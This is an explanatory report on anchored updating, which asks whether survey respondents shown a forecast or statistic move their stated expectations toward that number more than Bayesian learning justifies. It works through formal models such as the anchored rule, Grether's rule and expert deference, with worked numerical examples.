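# Anchored updating to numerical signals: do people set their expectations at the number they are shown?

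## The question, and the experiments that raise it

Anchored updating means revising a belief so that it ends up closer to a number the person has just seen than the information in that number justifies. The subject matters most to economists who run surveys. They show people a professional forecast, an official statistic or a market price, ask what those people expect, and often get an answer close to the number. Some of that closeness is ordinary learning, since forecasters follow the economy for a living and most households do not. The dispute is over how much is learning and how much comes from having just seen the number.

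An interviewer asks a survey respondent what inflation she expects over the next year, and she says 6%. The interviewer then tells her that professional forecasters expect 2%, and asks again.

We can't tell from her new answer alone how she arrived at it. If she answers 5%, she may be fairly confident in her own view and trust the forecasters only a little, or she may dislike the forecast for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. If she answers 3%, she may think the forecasters know more than she does but still give her old view some weight. Or careful weighing might have brought her only to 4%, and seeing the 2% pulled her down another point. If she answers 2%, she may never have had much idea about inflation and been glad to drop her guess of 6%. Or she may have repeated the forecast because it was the easiest thing to say, or because she assumed the interviewer wanted to hear it.

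The forecast of 2% is the signal. Before she hears it, she thinks a range of outcomes is possible, some more likely than others. The probability-weighted mean of those outcomes, 6%, is her prior expectation. Her posterior expectation is the same mean after she hears the signal. The perception gap is the signal minus the prior expectation, or 2 − 6 = −4 percentage points. An answer of 5% closes a quarter of the gap, 3% closes three quarters, and 2% closes all of it, which is full adoption. The learning rate is the share of the gap that people close, which researchers estimate for a whole sample. A rate of 0 means no movement, and a rate of 1 means that the average answer equals the signal.

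### How an information provision experiment works

Researchers turn this exchange into an experiment because they often cannot change the thing they care about. As Haaland, König and colleagues (2024) point out in *Information Experiments*, nobody can alter a worker's real prospects at other firms for the sake of a study, but a researcher can alter what the worker believes about them. Vilfort and Zhang, in *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*, an article of 2025, set out the usual sequence. (TSLS is two-stage least squares, a statistical method for estimating causal effects.)

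1. The researchers ask every respondent for a prior expectation.
2. They assign respondents at random to a treatment group or a control group.
3. They show the treatment group a signal.
4. They ask everyone for a posterior expectation, and record decisions or plans that might depend on it.

At the third step, the control group sees either no information (a passive control) or different information from the treatment group (an active control). Vilfort and Zhang's example of a passive control is a study by Jäger and colleagues, who asked workers what they could earn in another job and then told only the treatment group the average wage of similar workers. Roth and Wohlfart used an active control. They asked households how likely a recession was, then showed one group an optimistic forecaster's prediction and the other a pessimistic forecaster's.

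Both designs have weaknesses. People in a passive control group may look up the answer after being asked a question they could not answer well. An active control works best when respondents find the two numbers equally credible, but they may find a forecast less credible if it contradicts what they believe. An active control does even out the side effects of receiving any information at all, such as feeling less uncertain, but it does not even out anchoring. If people move toward whatever number they see, one group moves toward the optimist's number and the other toward the pessimist's, so the difference between the groups includes the effect of anchoring.

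Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia (2014), in *Inflation Expectations, Learning and Supermarket Prices*, ran a passive-control experiment on inflation. In September 2013 they recruited 3,945 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them what inflation had been over the previous twelve months. One group then saw a table of recent inflation statistics averaging 1.5%, while a control group of 783 saw nothing. (Other groups saw supermarket prices, with or without the statistics, or the price of an invented product.) Everyone then said what inflation they expected over the next twelve months. Participants were not paid extra for accuracy. The average belief about past inflation across the sample was 5.07%, so the average perception gap, the statistics minus the belief, was about −3.6 percentage points.

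An advantage of this experiment is that the first question was about the past and the last was about the future. Haaland and colleagues recommend adding measures that do not simply repeat the first question, because people asked for the same belief twice may stick to their first answer to be consistent, or guess at what the experimenter is after. The disadvantage is that the arithmetic needs an extra step, which requires a model of how people learn.

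### What Bayes' rule requires

How far should the respondent with the 6% expectation move? Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for revising beliefs on new evidence, gives a definite answer once we know how sure she was and how noisy she takes the forecast to be. Researchers in this field commonly assume that her prior beliefs and the signal's errors both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Her new expectation is then a weighted average of the signal and her old expectation:

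posterior mean = r × signal + (1 − r) × prior mean

r = prior variance / (prior variance + signal noise variance)

The prior variance is large if she was unsure of her 6%, and the signal noise variance is large if she thinks such forecasts often miss by a lot. The Bayesian weight r therefore rises with her uncertainty and falls with her doubts about the source. If her prior variance is three times the noise variance, r is 0.75 and she should answer 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3%. If the noise variance is three times her prior variance, r is 0.25 and she should answer 5%. A posterior expectation of exactly 2% needs r = 1, which in the formula means that she regards the forecast as free of error or, as a limiting case, that her prior is so vague that it carries no weight.

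Her uncertainty should shrink too. The posterior variance is (1 − r) times the prior variance, so in the 3% case she ends up with a quarter of the variance she started with. People who have received relevant information should therefore be more confident in their answers, which Cavallo and colleagues list among the model's testable predictions.

The noise variance in the formula is the one the respondent perceives. A respondent who wrongly believes that forecasters never err can adopt their number and still follow Bayes' rule exactly, because her only mistake is about how accurate forecasters are. A researcher therefore cannot call a large change in expectations excessive without knowing, or assuming, how accurate the respondent thought the source was.

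For the same reason, it helps to distinguish r from the learning rate. Vilfort and Zhang call r the "learning rate", which is fine if everyone is Bayesian. But an experiment measures the share of the gap that people close, for whatever reason. If people also move toward the number simply because they were shown it, that share will exceed r.

The pull can go unnoticed in both control designs. If r is 0.5, in a passive design our respondent moves from 6% to 4% on seeing the 2% forecast, while a neighbour who started at 0% moves up to 1%. Because one answer falls and the other rises, a simple average of the two changes understates how much people learned, so researchers have to take account of each person's perception gap. In an active design with forecasts of 2% and 4%, our respondent would answer 4% or 5%, depending on her group, and the neighbour 1% or 2%, a difference of one point for each.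 If everybody just repeated the number they saw, the difference between the groups would be two points, the same as if r were 1 and respondents trusted the forecasters completely.

The formula also provides the extra step that Cavallo and colleagues needed, which they illustrate with invented figures. Suppose that in the control group each additional point of perceived past inflation goes with half a point of expected future inflation. Suppose also that, among people who believed past inflation was 10%, some are told it was 20%. If those people then expect one point more future inflation than the rest, their belief about past inflation must have risen by two points, to 12%. Since 12 = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20, they gave the signal a weight of 0.2. This calculation is valid only if the extra point reflects a changed belief about the past, which anchoring puts in doubt.

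### Three meanings of "anchoring"

Psychologists, survey researchers and central bankers all talk about anchoring, and they do not mean the same thing.

The psychologists' sense of "anchoring" goes back to Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each quantity, they first spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participant to get a number between 0 and 100. The participant said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, and then gave an estimate by moving up or down from it. For the African countries, the median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10, and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

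A spin of a wheel carries no information about the United Nations, so in the formula its noise is infinite, r is zero, and the two medians should have been about the same. They differed by 20 points. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from a value, move away from it in the right direction, and stop too soon. People can also produce the starting value themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. Students who saw the product written from 8 down to 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw it written from 1 up to 8 gave 512, presumably because each group extrapolated from the first few multiplications. The correct answer is 40,320. Anchoring has since become a research tool, and *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) uses anchors to shift beliefs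 about the economy in experiments on Israeli respondents.

Central bankers use "anchored" to mean nearly the opposite. An anchored survey respondent moves to the new number, while expectations that are well anchored in the central bankers' sense hardly move. Bernanke (2007), in *Inflation Expectations and Inflation Forecasting*, a speech he gave as chairman of the Federal Reserve, defined anchored expectations as "relatively insensitive to incoming data". The public's long-run inflation expectation is well anchored if it hardly changes after a spell of unusually high inflation, and poorly anchored if it rises considerably after a short spell. Bernanke suggested explaining this through learning. When the public is confident in its estimate of long-run inflation, new information has little effect on that estimate, which corresponds to a small prior variance and a small r.

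This report uses "anchoring" as survey researchers do, to mean adopting a number that does carry information. The proposed mechanism comes from the wheel-of-fortune experiment, where any movement toward the number is a mistake. Anchoring on a professional forecast is much harder to study because some movement is right, and the error, if there is one, is moving too far. The 1974 result shows that arbitrary numbers can shift estimates, but not that the shift is large when people already hold a view on the question and can judge the number's source.

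### How the worry entered survey research

A person who hears that inflation was 2% may afterwards report an expectation nearer 2% to please the interviewer, to avoid looking ignorant, or because of unconscious numerical anchoring. Cavallo and colleagues called all of these spurious learning, as opposed to genuine learning. In a 2014 working paper, published as a journal article in 2017, they described the problem as one of the most common criticisms of survey experiments. They built tests into their experiment to distinguish spurious from genuine learning, and concluded that the worry was justified. Ten years after the working paper, Haaland and colleagues still listed numerical anchoring as a significant concern for anyone who collects numerical answers after showing people a number.

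Vilfort and Zhang state the problem formally in the online appendix to their article. They define a family of "anchored" rules that mix the Bayesian posterior with a second belief, which may itself depend on the signal. They treat the worry about survey answers as the case where this second belief is complete certainty that the signal is right. They wanted to find out which statistical methods still work when people behave this way, and did not estimate how common the behaviour is.

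Researchers can explain an answer close to the signal in three ways. On the Bayesian account, the respondent weighs the number against what she already believed, and moves a long way because she was unsure or trusts the source. On the anchoring account, seeing the number shifts her answer toward it by more than what she learned from it can explain, whether or not she likes what it implies. On the motivated-reasoning account, how far she moves depends on what she would like to be true, so she moves further toward a welcome forecast than an unwelcome one.

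## A formal model: part Bayesian, part the number itself

Vilfort and Zhang's anchored updating rule turns the anchoring account into a formula, in which our respondent's new belief is an average of two others:

new belief = τ × anchor belief + (1 − τ) × Bayesian posterior

The anchoring weight τ runs from 0 to 1 and can differ from person to person. For numerical anchoring, the anchor belief is certainty that the true value equals the signal. A person with τ = 0 is a plain Bayesian, and a person with τ = 1 adopts the signal whatever she believed before.

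In a June 2024 draft, Vilfort and Zhang still gave each person a single anchor belief within an experimental group. For numerical anchoring, the anchor belief has to vary with the signal. If a person hears 3% instead of 2%, her anchor belief has to be certainty that the true value is 3%.

There is a small technical snag. They write the rule with probability densities, which are curves whose area gives probabilities. A single point has no area, so no ordinary curve can represent certainty that inflation will be exactly 2%. Vilfort and Zhang's 2025 setup gets round this by allowing densities that count individual points as well as areas. It is simpler to write the rule for probabilities directly. For any range of outcomes:

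probability of the range = τ × (1 if it contains the signal, otherwise 0) + (1 − τ) × its Bayesian probability

If τ is 0.4, she gives at least a 40% probability to any range that contains 2%, however narrow.

### What the rule predicts for one respondent

Averaging two beliefs also averages their means. The mean of the anchor belief is the signal, and the Bayesian mean is the familiar weighted average, here in square brackets:

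posterior expectation = τ × signal + (1 − τ) × [r × signal + (1 − r) × prior expectation]

Collecting the terms that multiply the signal gives its total weight, w:

w = τ + (1 − τ) × r = r + τ × (1 − r)

In the second form, learning closes a share r of the perception gap, and anchoring closes a share τ of the rest.

With a prior expectation of 6%, a signal of 2%, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.4, the Bayesian mean is 4% and the anchored mean is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2%. The expectation therefore moves 2.8 of the 4 percentage points between the prior and the signal, which matches the formula's weight of w = 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7.

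Her uncertainty is less obvious. Say her prior variance was 4, which makes the Bayesian posterior variance 2. The anchor belief has no variance at all, so one might expect anchoring to make her more confident. But averaging two beliefs with different means adds some spread:

anchored variance = (1 − τ) × Bayesian variance + τ × (1 − τ) × (Bayesian mean − signal)²

This comes to 0.6 × 2 + 0.24 × 2² = 2.16, slightly more than the Bayesian value of 2. She is undecided between 2% and about 4%.

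The extra spread grows with the gap. If she had started at 4% instead of 6%, the anchored variance would have been 1.44, well below the Bayesian figure. If she had started at 9%, it would have been 4.14, and the forecast would have left her less sure than she was before. This cannot happen to a Bayesian with normally distributed beliefs and a known amount of noise, because her variance shrinks by the same proportion whatever the forecast is.

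These variance predictions assume that the rule describes what she actually believes. If she repeats the forecast because it is the easiest thing to say, her beliefs may not have changed. The formula for the mean can still describe her answer in that case, but the formula for the variance is a poor guide to how sure she feels.

### Why the average answer cannot reveal τ

A respondent with no anchoring would also answer 3.2% if her r were 0.7. More generally, any r between 0 and 0.7 gives the same answer if the anchoring weight is (0.7 − r) / (1 − r).

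| Bayesian weight r | Anchoring weight τ | Answer after the 2% forecast | Answer if she knew the number was worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 3.2% | 6.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.2% | 4.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 3.2% | 3.2% |

A researcher who measures a learning rate of 0.7 has measured w, but every row of the table is consistent with that value. Showing people different forecasts doesn't help tell the rows apart as long as r and τ stay the same, because every row implies that people close 70% of any gap. The researcher usually can't calculate r and subtract it either, since r depends on how accurate the respondent thinks the forecasters are.

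Changing r does help. If the signal is worthless, like the spin of a wheel, r is 0. It is also 0 if the respondent is certain of her prior expectation, since her prior variance is then 0. In both cases a Bayesian stays at 6%, while w falls only to τ. The answers, shown in the last column of the table, now differ from row to row. This is the idea behind showing people placebo numbers, which have no bearing on the question.

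The inference depends on τ staying constant as r changes, and I would not expect it to stay constant for people who are certain. Someone who knows she has two children will not say 3.2 because an interviewer mentioned the number five. If certainty weakens the pull as well as the learning, we learn little about unsure people from finding that confident people ignore the number. Using a worthless number raises a similar problem, because people may find it easier to set aside than a forecast, or may not believe that it is worthless.

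### When the anchor is the old belief

The anchor belief can be the person's own prior belief instead of certainty about the signal. The same rule then describes someone who updates too little. Vilfort and Zhang identify this case with conservatism, which the psychologist Ward Edwards described in 1968. The weight on the signal becomes (1 − τ) × r. If r = 0.5 and τ = 0.4, the weight is 0.3 and our respondent answers 4.8%.

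Conservatism can also affect whether people follow their plans and how others persuade them. *Conservative Updating* (2021) points out that a conservative person who plans to switch investments if certain news arrives may not switch when it does, because her beliefs haven't moved far enough. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that someone trying to persuade a conservative person often gains from releasing information in stages, which never helps with a Bayesian in the standard model.

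One person could feel both pulls. Let the signal's pull have weight τₛ and the old belief's pull have weight τₚ, with the Bayesian posterior getting the rest. The total weight on the signal is then:

w = τₛ + (1 − τₛ − τₚ) × r

When both pulls are 0.2, w is 0.2 + 0.6r. At r = 0.5 this gives 0.5, so her answer is the Bayesian 4% even though she puts only 60% of the weight on Bayes' rule. She would overreact to a worthless number, closing 20% of the gap instead of none, and underreact to a perfect one, closing 80% instead of all of it. An answer that matches Bayes' rule at one level of signal quality is therefore weak evidence against anchoring.

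Both kinds of anchor look like cases of a more general formula. de Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study how to persuade people who make mistakes with probabilities, and one family of mistakes in their model is the "affine distortion", a weighted average of the correct Bayesian posterior and some given belief. The given belief might be the prior, or an even spread over all outcomes, or an ideal that the person would like to be true. (They also let a person choose how far to distort, which gives τ a motivated reading.)

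Numerical anchoring shares this formula but violates their method's requirement that two signals carrying the same information lead to the same belief, however the signals are labeled. If a forecaster is known to always announce one percentage point less than he expects, a Bayesian who hears 1% infers 2% and moves to 4%, as before. But someone pulled toward the announced number itself answers 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8%, whereas an announcement of 2% from an unbiased forecaster would have led her to 3.2%.

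That difference of 0.4 points, for a one-point change in the label, is τ. In principle, a researcher could measure anchoring by giving two groups the same information under different numbers. This works only if respondents fully correct for the forecaster's habit. Someone who understood the habit but added back only half a point would look anchored even if they weren't.

### Grether's rule: misjudging how much each side is worth

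Another way to depart from Bayes' rule is to use the right ingredients in the wrong strengths. The economist David Grether proposed a rule of this kind in 1980, and it has become the most common specification of non-Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each outcome by the likelihood, which is how probable the signal would be if that outcome were true. Grether's rule first raises each of them to a power:

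new probability ∝ likelihoodᵇ × priorᵃ

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If both exponents are 1, this is Bayes' rule. If a is below 1, the person gives her prior too little weight, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. If b is above 1, she reads too much into the signal.

With normal distributions the rule simplifies. Raising a normal curve to a power leaves its centre where it was and divides its variance by that power. A person who follows Grether's rule therefore behaves like a Bayesian whose prior variance is 1/a times the true one and whose noise variance is 1/b times the true one. Putting those variances into the formula for r gives her weight on the signal:

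w = b × r / (b × r + a × (1 − r))

Our respondent, with r = 0.5, answers 3.2% whenever b is 7/3 times a. If a is 1 and b is 7/3, her posterior variance is 1.2, and her beliefs are exactly those of a Bayesian who overestimates the forecast's accuracy. If a is 3/7 and b is 1, the mean is the same but the variance is 2.8, because she has discarded part of what she knew. The anchored rule gave a variance of 2.16, so three people who all answer 3.2% can differ a good deal in how sure they are.

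When a is 0, she neglects her prior completely, so w is 1 and she answers exactly 2%. An anchored respondent with τ = 1 gives the same answer, but under the rule she is certain of it. The respondent who neglects her prior is still uncertain because the forecast is noisy. With a noise variance of 4, she gives a 95% probability to inflation between about −2% and 6%. A researcher who records only the 2% can't distinguish the two respondents.

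*Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) reviews a 1973 experiment by Kahneman and Tversky that shows how strong this neglect can be. Participants read a description of a man and judged how likely he was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group had heard that 70% of the people described were engineers, the other that 30% were. Bayes' rule implies that the odds of his being an engineer should be about 5.4 times as high in the first group, however participants interpreted the description. The average answers, over five descriptions, were 55% and 50%, so the odds were only about 1.2 times as high.

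Taken at face value, these averages imply an exponent a of about 0.12. If our respondent neglected her own view of inflation that much and read the forecast correctly, w would be 0.89 and she would answer about 2.4%. Base-rate neglect alone could produce an answer close to the signal, without any pull from the number itself. I would not put much weight on the figure, though, because participants in the 1973 experiment neglected a statistic that the experimenters had just given them, and a respondent may hold her own opinion more firmly.

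People also seem to underweight new evidence. Benjamin and colleagues conclude from data published by Griffin and Tversky in 1992 that participants underweighted both the base rate and the signal. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (Howe, Perfors and colleagues, 2022) describes the same tendency in earlier research, with variation across people and situations. With normal distributions, underweighting both equally leaves the mean unchanged. If a and b are both 0.5, our respondent gives the Bayesian answer of 4%, but her variance is 4 instead of 2.

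Grether's rule and anchoring differ when the signal is worthless. As r falls to 0, Grether's w also falls to 0, provided the respondent gives her prior any weight. Her expectation stays at 6%, while an anchored respondent with τ = 0.4 moves to 4.4%. Base-rate neglect still makes her less certain, because she gives her prior less weight even when the new information is useless. With a = 3/7, her variance would rise from 4 to 9.3.

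Grether's rule is also sensitive to how people divide up the possibilities. Benjamin and colleagues give the example of a manager who compares two employees, Heidi and Tarso. Under the rule, she will doubt Heidi more if she splits "Heidi is less effective" into "less effective but competent" and "less effective and incompetent". The same problem could arise in a survey where people report probabilities for several ranges of inflation. Under the anchored rule, the division makes no difference, because an average of two sets of consistent probabilities is also consistent.

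Researchers usually estimate Grether's exponents by regressing people's log posterior odds on the log likelihood ratio and the log prior odds. This works in a laboratory, where the experimenter draws balls from an urn of known composition and can calculate the likelihoods. In a survey about inflation, the researcher doesn't know the likelihoods the respondent has in mind.

### Bayesians who look anchored

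A Bayesian's beliefs can also have a spike at 2%, so even if we see the full spread of a person's beliefs, the spike alone doesn't tell us whether they are anchored. Until now we have assumed that a Bayesian's beliefs form a single bell curve and that only an anchored respondent has a spike as well.

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, consider a person who follows Bayes' rule but doubts what she has been told about where a signal came from. She works out a Bayesian posterior under the stated account and another under an alternative of her own, then takes a weighted average of the two. The weights shift toward whichever account made the signal more likely. Their example is an email from a work acquaintance asking for money. Such a request is so unlikely from the acquaintance that the recipient suspects a scam.

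Their model has a finite number of possible outcomes, but the logic carries over to the inflation forecast. Suppose that, before hearing the forecast of 2%, our respondent gives a 56% chance to the forecasters being infallible and a 44% chance to their being ordinary forecasters with a noise variance of 4. If they are infallible, inflation will be exactly 2%. If they are ordinary, her posterior has a mean of 4% and a variance of 2. She expected 6%, and a forecast as low as 2% is more likely if the forecasters make mistakes, so her confidence in their infallibility falls from 56% to 40%. She ends up with 40% on exactly 2% and 60% on the bell curve around 4%, the same beliefs as an anchored respondent with τ = 0.4.

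Believing that forecasters might be infallible is odd, but it doesn't violate the rules of probability. So even a full record of this woman's beliefs after one forecast can't show whether she anchored on the number or trusted it too much.

Fumarola, Kusmierz and Dekker (2024), in *"Bayesian anchoring" and the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes*, arrive at the same mathematics by modelling choices between risky options under time pressure. They treat the anchor as a person's starting point instead of as a distortion at the end. The person begins with a spike of belief at the anchor and a bell curve centred on it, then adjusts using what she knows. In the survey, the forecast of 2% becomes her starting belief and her own sense that inflation is about 6% becomes the new evidence, which reverses the usual order. If the spike holds 56% of her belief at the start, and the bell curve and the evidence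 each have a variance of 4, she too finishes with 40% of her belief on 2% and the rest in a bell curve around 4%.

In both models, unlike the anchored rule, the share of the gap a respondent closes depends on the size of the gap. With τ fixed at 0.4 and r at 0.5, an anchored respondent closes 70% of every gap. In the other two models, the weight on the spike depends on how well 2% fits with everything else she knows. With the same starting figures, she would close 81% of a one-point gap, 70% of a four-point gap, and 52% of an eight-point gap.

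*Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) describes a related rule. A person averages two Bayesian updates, one from her actual prior and one from a second set of beliefs, with weights that again depend on how likely the news was under each. So weights that shift with the news are fairly common in models that build the mixture from Bayes' rule.

A researcher could look for this pattern by comparing people with small and large gaps. A share that falls as the gap grows would be evidence against a fixed τ, but it would not prove that people are Bayesian, because a number might also have less pull when it seems absurd. People with large gaps may also differ in other ways. For example, they may be less sure of their answers, which would raise r and hide the decline.

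### One person who mixes, or many people who differ

Anchoring can produce a learning rate of 0.7 in two quite different samples. In one, everyone follows the anchored rule with τ = 0.4. In the other, 40% of people adopt the forecast outright and 60% are Bayesians with r = 0.5. If everyone starts at 6% and the forecast is 2%, the average answer in the second sample is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2%, the same as in the first.

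In the first sample everybody says 3.2%, while in the second 40% say 2% and 60% say 4%. If people start from different expectations, a graph of their new answers against their prior expectations would show the first sample as a single line, on which each extra point of prior expectation adds 0.3 points to the answer. The second sample would form two lines, one flat at 2% and one on which each extra point adds half a point. A regression fitted to everyone in either sample would give a slope of 0.3, as long as the adopters' prior expectations resemble everybody else's.

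Each person in the first sample has a variance of 2.16. In the second, the adopters have a variance of 0 and the Bayesians have a variance of 2, for an average of 1.2 across the sample. The remaining 0.96 comes from disagreement between people.

The distinction matters for correcting the data. If only a minority repeats the forecast, a researcher could in principle set those answers aside and learn from the rest, but this doesn't work if everyone is slightly anchored, because every answer is then biased toward the forecast.

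*Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2026) shows that averages can hide biases common among individuals. In this laboratory experiment, participants saw some draws from an urn and estimated the percentage of red balls in it, reporting whole distributions of belief instead of single guesses. When the statistical model allowed only for base-rate neglect and for reading too much into the draws, both appeared in the pooled data. When the model allowed for more kinds of bias, only base-rate neglect remained. Yet individuals differed widely, and the most common bias among them, the belief that a streak will continue, did not appear in the pooled results. Participants saw evidence about the answer but no proposed answer, so the experiment did not directly test whether a number people are shown pulls their expectations toward it. The results do suggest that a single τ fitted to a whole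 sample may not describe any individual in it.

Even individual answers need care, because survey questions do not always make clear whether respondents should give the mean, the median or the most likely value of their beliefs. Our anchored respondent has a mean of 3.2%. Her median is about 2.6%, so she thinks inflation is as likely to be above that value as below it. Her single most likely value is 2%. If the interviewer asks what inflation will "most likely" be and she takes the words literally, she repeats the forecast exactly, although she gives it only 40% of the weight in her beliefs.

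## When adopting the number is the rational response

Bayes' rule sometimes requires a respondent to drop her own figure of 6% and repeat the forecast of 2%, even if she knows that forecasters often miss. An answer that looks like a clear case of anchoring can therefore be rational. The formula for r suggests otherwise because it treats a signal as the true value plus an unrelated error, which describes a thermometer reading but not a good forecast.

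### Measurements and forecasts

Suppose the respondent and a forecaster both start by expecting 6% inflation, with a variance of 4. The forecaster then looks at an early indicator that equals future inflation plus an error whose variance is also 4. It reads −2%. Knowing how noisy the indicator is, the forecaster weights the reading and the starting expectation equally and announces 2%.

If the respondent saw the indicator herself, she should do the same and answer 2%. If she hears only the forecast, she should also answer 2%, because the forecaster has already corrected for the noise. If she averaged the forecast with her own 6%, she would answer 4% and count the starting expectation twice.

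The indicator varies more than inflation does, with a variance of 8 against 4. An extreme reading is therefore probably due partly to error, and inflation will on average be closer to 6% than the reading is. The forecast varies less than inflation, with a variance of 2, and it is calibrated, which means that when the forecaster announces 2%, for example, inflation averages 2%.

Calibration alone doesn't settle what a person shown a forecast should answer, because she might know something the forecaster doesn't. If the forecaster knows everything she knows, she should adopt the forecast exactly. The proof uses the law of iterated expectations, under which an expectation based on less information is the average, given that information, of the expectation based on more.

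Call her information I and the forecaster's information J, where J includes all of I. The forecast is f = E[inflation | J], the expected value of inflation given J. Once she has heard it, she knows I and f, so her new expectation is:

E[inflation | I, f] = E[ E[inflation | J] | I, f ] = E[ f | I, f ] = f

The first step uses the law, which applies because the forecaster knows both I and f. The second step writes the inner expectation as f. The last step holds because she has heard f and so knows its value.

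The proof doesn't require normal distributions or an accurate forecaster. In the example, she ends up expecting 2% inflation with a variance of 2, so she still thinks it could easily be 1% or 4%. An anchored respondent with τ = 1, by contrast, would be certain of 2%.

The proof assumes that the two of them would draw the same conclusion from the same information, that the forecaster announces an honest expectation, and that she believes both. If she thinks forecasters exaggerate to get attention, she should correct for that. But the forecaster doesn't have to know everything she knows, as long as her extra information wouldn't change the forecast. A forecaster would probably learn very little about national inflation from the cost of one household's groceries, while a homeowner may know a good deal about prices on her own street that a national house-price forecaster doesn't. Fully adopting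 the forecast could therefore be sensible in an inflation survey and a mistake in a housing survey.

### When both sides know something

Now suppose she has useful evidence of her own. She and the forecaster start from a shared expectation m, which they hold with precision c, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. The forecaster then sees evidence x with precision a, and she sees evidence y with precision b. (These a and b are unrelated to Grether's exponents.) The errors in x and y are independent.

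With normal distributions, a Bayesian weights each ingredient by its precision. The forecast f and her prior expectation p are therefore:

f = (cm + ax) / (c + a)

p = (cm + by) / (c + b)

Someone who had seen all the evidence would expect (cm + ax + by) / (a + b + c). She never sees x, but she can work out from the forecast that ax = (c + a)f − cm. In the same way, by = (c + b)p − cm. Putting these into the expression gives the pooled mean:

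pooled mean = ((c + a)f + (c + b)p − cm) / (a + b + c)

Both f and p already contain the shared starting expectation, so adding them counts it twice. The formula subtracts cm to remove the duplicate.

If she has no evidence, b is 0 and p equals m. The last two terms on top then cancel, and the pooled mean is f, as in the proof. When b is above 0, it helps to rearrange the formula:

pooled mean = f + (y − f) × b / (a + b + c)

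She should start at the forecast and move part of the way toward her own evidence, with the fraction depending on how good that evidence is. If m = 4, a = 2 and b = c = 1, a prior expectation of 6% means her evidence pointed to 8%. When she hears the 2% forecast, she should answer 2 + (8 − 2) × ¼ = 3.5%.

The pooled mean can also be higher or lower than both views. Let m = 0 and a = b = c = 1, and suppose the forecast and her prior expectation are both 2%. The formula gives (4 + 4 − 0) / 3, or about 2.67%. She and the forecaster must each have seen evidence pointing to 4% and halved it out of caution. Two independent readings of 4% justify less caution than one, so both should raise their estimates when they learn that they agree.

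A rational survey respondent could therefore move away from the forecast she is shown. With the same precisions and a shared starting expectation of 2%, a respondent who expects 6% and hears a forecast of 5.5% should raise her answer to 7%. A researcher who assumes that learning always means moving toward the signal would record her as having moved the wrong way.

The calculation requires information that surveys rarely collect, including the shared starting point and the quality of each side's evidence. It also has to account for evidence the two sides share. If she and the forecaster formed their views from the same newspaper report, that report belongs in m and c, and counting it as two independent pieces of evidence would make her update too far.

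### Deferring to experts

Philosophers have studied the same problem with probabilities in place of expectations. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, adapts a definition that Haim Gaifman proposed in 1988. Let P be your own probabilities. You treat an adviser as an expert if, for every proposition H and every set of probabilities P′ that you think she might have:

P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H)

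If the weather forecaster gives rain a 60% chance, so do you. This is full adoption for probabilities.

Elga's main objection is that hardly anyone deserves such complete deference. You would believe a forecaster who was confident of snow tomorrow, but if she were confident it would rain eggplants, you would conclude that she was crazy. A survey respondent might likewise adopt any inflation forecast between 0% and 10% but dismiss one of 400%. You also can't be certain that you have picked a good adviser.

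*Two mistakes about credence and chance* (Hall, 2004) distinguishes two kinds of expert. You defer to a database expert because she has more information than you do, and to an analyst expert because she is better at judging what information implies. The iterated-expectations proof concerns a pure database expert, since it assumes that the respondent would reason from the forecaster's data as well as the forecaster does. Most people probably defer to professional forecasters for both reasons.

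The difficulty with database experts is that they seldom have all of your information. In Elga's example, you have been secretly seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, gives rain a 5% chance. You shouldn't adopt her 5%. You should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls this treating her as a guru:

P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

Here X is whatever you know and she doesn't. The pooled mean follows this rule. A forecaster who learned the respondent's evidence y would move from f toward y by the share b / (a + b + c) and arrive at the respondent's own best answer.

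The guru rule is harder to follow when the adviser is an analyst expert. Our respondent can't ask the forecasters to redo their forecast with her grocery bills included. If she guesses how the bills would change it, she is relying on her own judgment, which she had hoped to replace with theirs.

The same reasoning applies to your future self, whom the Reflection Principle says you should treat as an expert. If you know that tomorrow you will give rain a 25% chance, you should give it 25% now. The law of iterated expectations supports this if tomorrow you will still know everything you know today and will reason well. Elga discusses two cases where the principle fails. Joe is sure he had sushi for breakfast, and knows that in a year he will have forgotten. Bob expects to be drunk at midnight and confident that he can drive. Treating the future self as a guru solves Joe's problem, because Joe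 can ask what he would believe in a year if he still had today's memories. It doesn't help Bob, because his judgment will be impaired.

### Disagreeing with an equal

The pooling formula assumes that people differ only in the evidence they have seen. It therefore doesn't cover two people who study the same evidence, regard each other as equally good judges, and reach opposite conclusions.

Elga defends the "equal weight view" of disagreement. On this view, when you learn that someone disagrees with you, your probability of being right should be the one you would have given, before thinking the question through, for a disagreement arising in these circumstances. If you consider the other person an equal, that probability is normally 50%.

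The argument is that any other response would let you credit yourself with better judgment without evidence. Imagine that you and a friend each judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. Suppose you were entitled to be 70% confident of being right whenever you disagreed. After many disagreements, you could conclude that your friend had made most of the mistakes and that you were the better judge, even though you had only compared your answers with hers.

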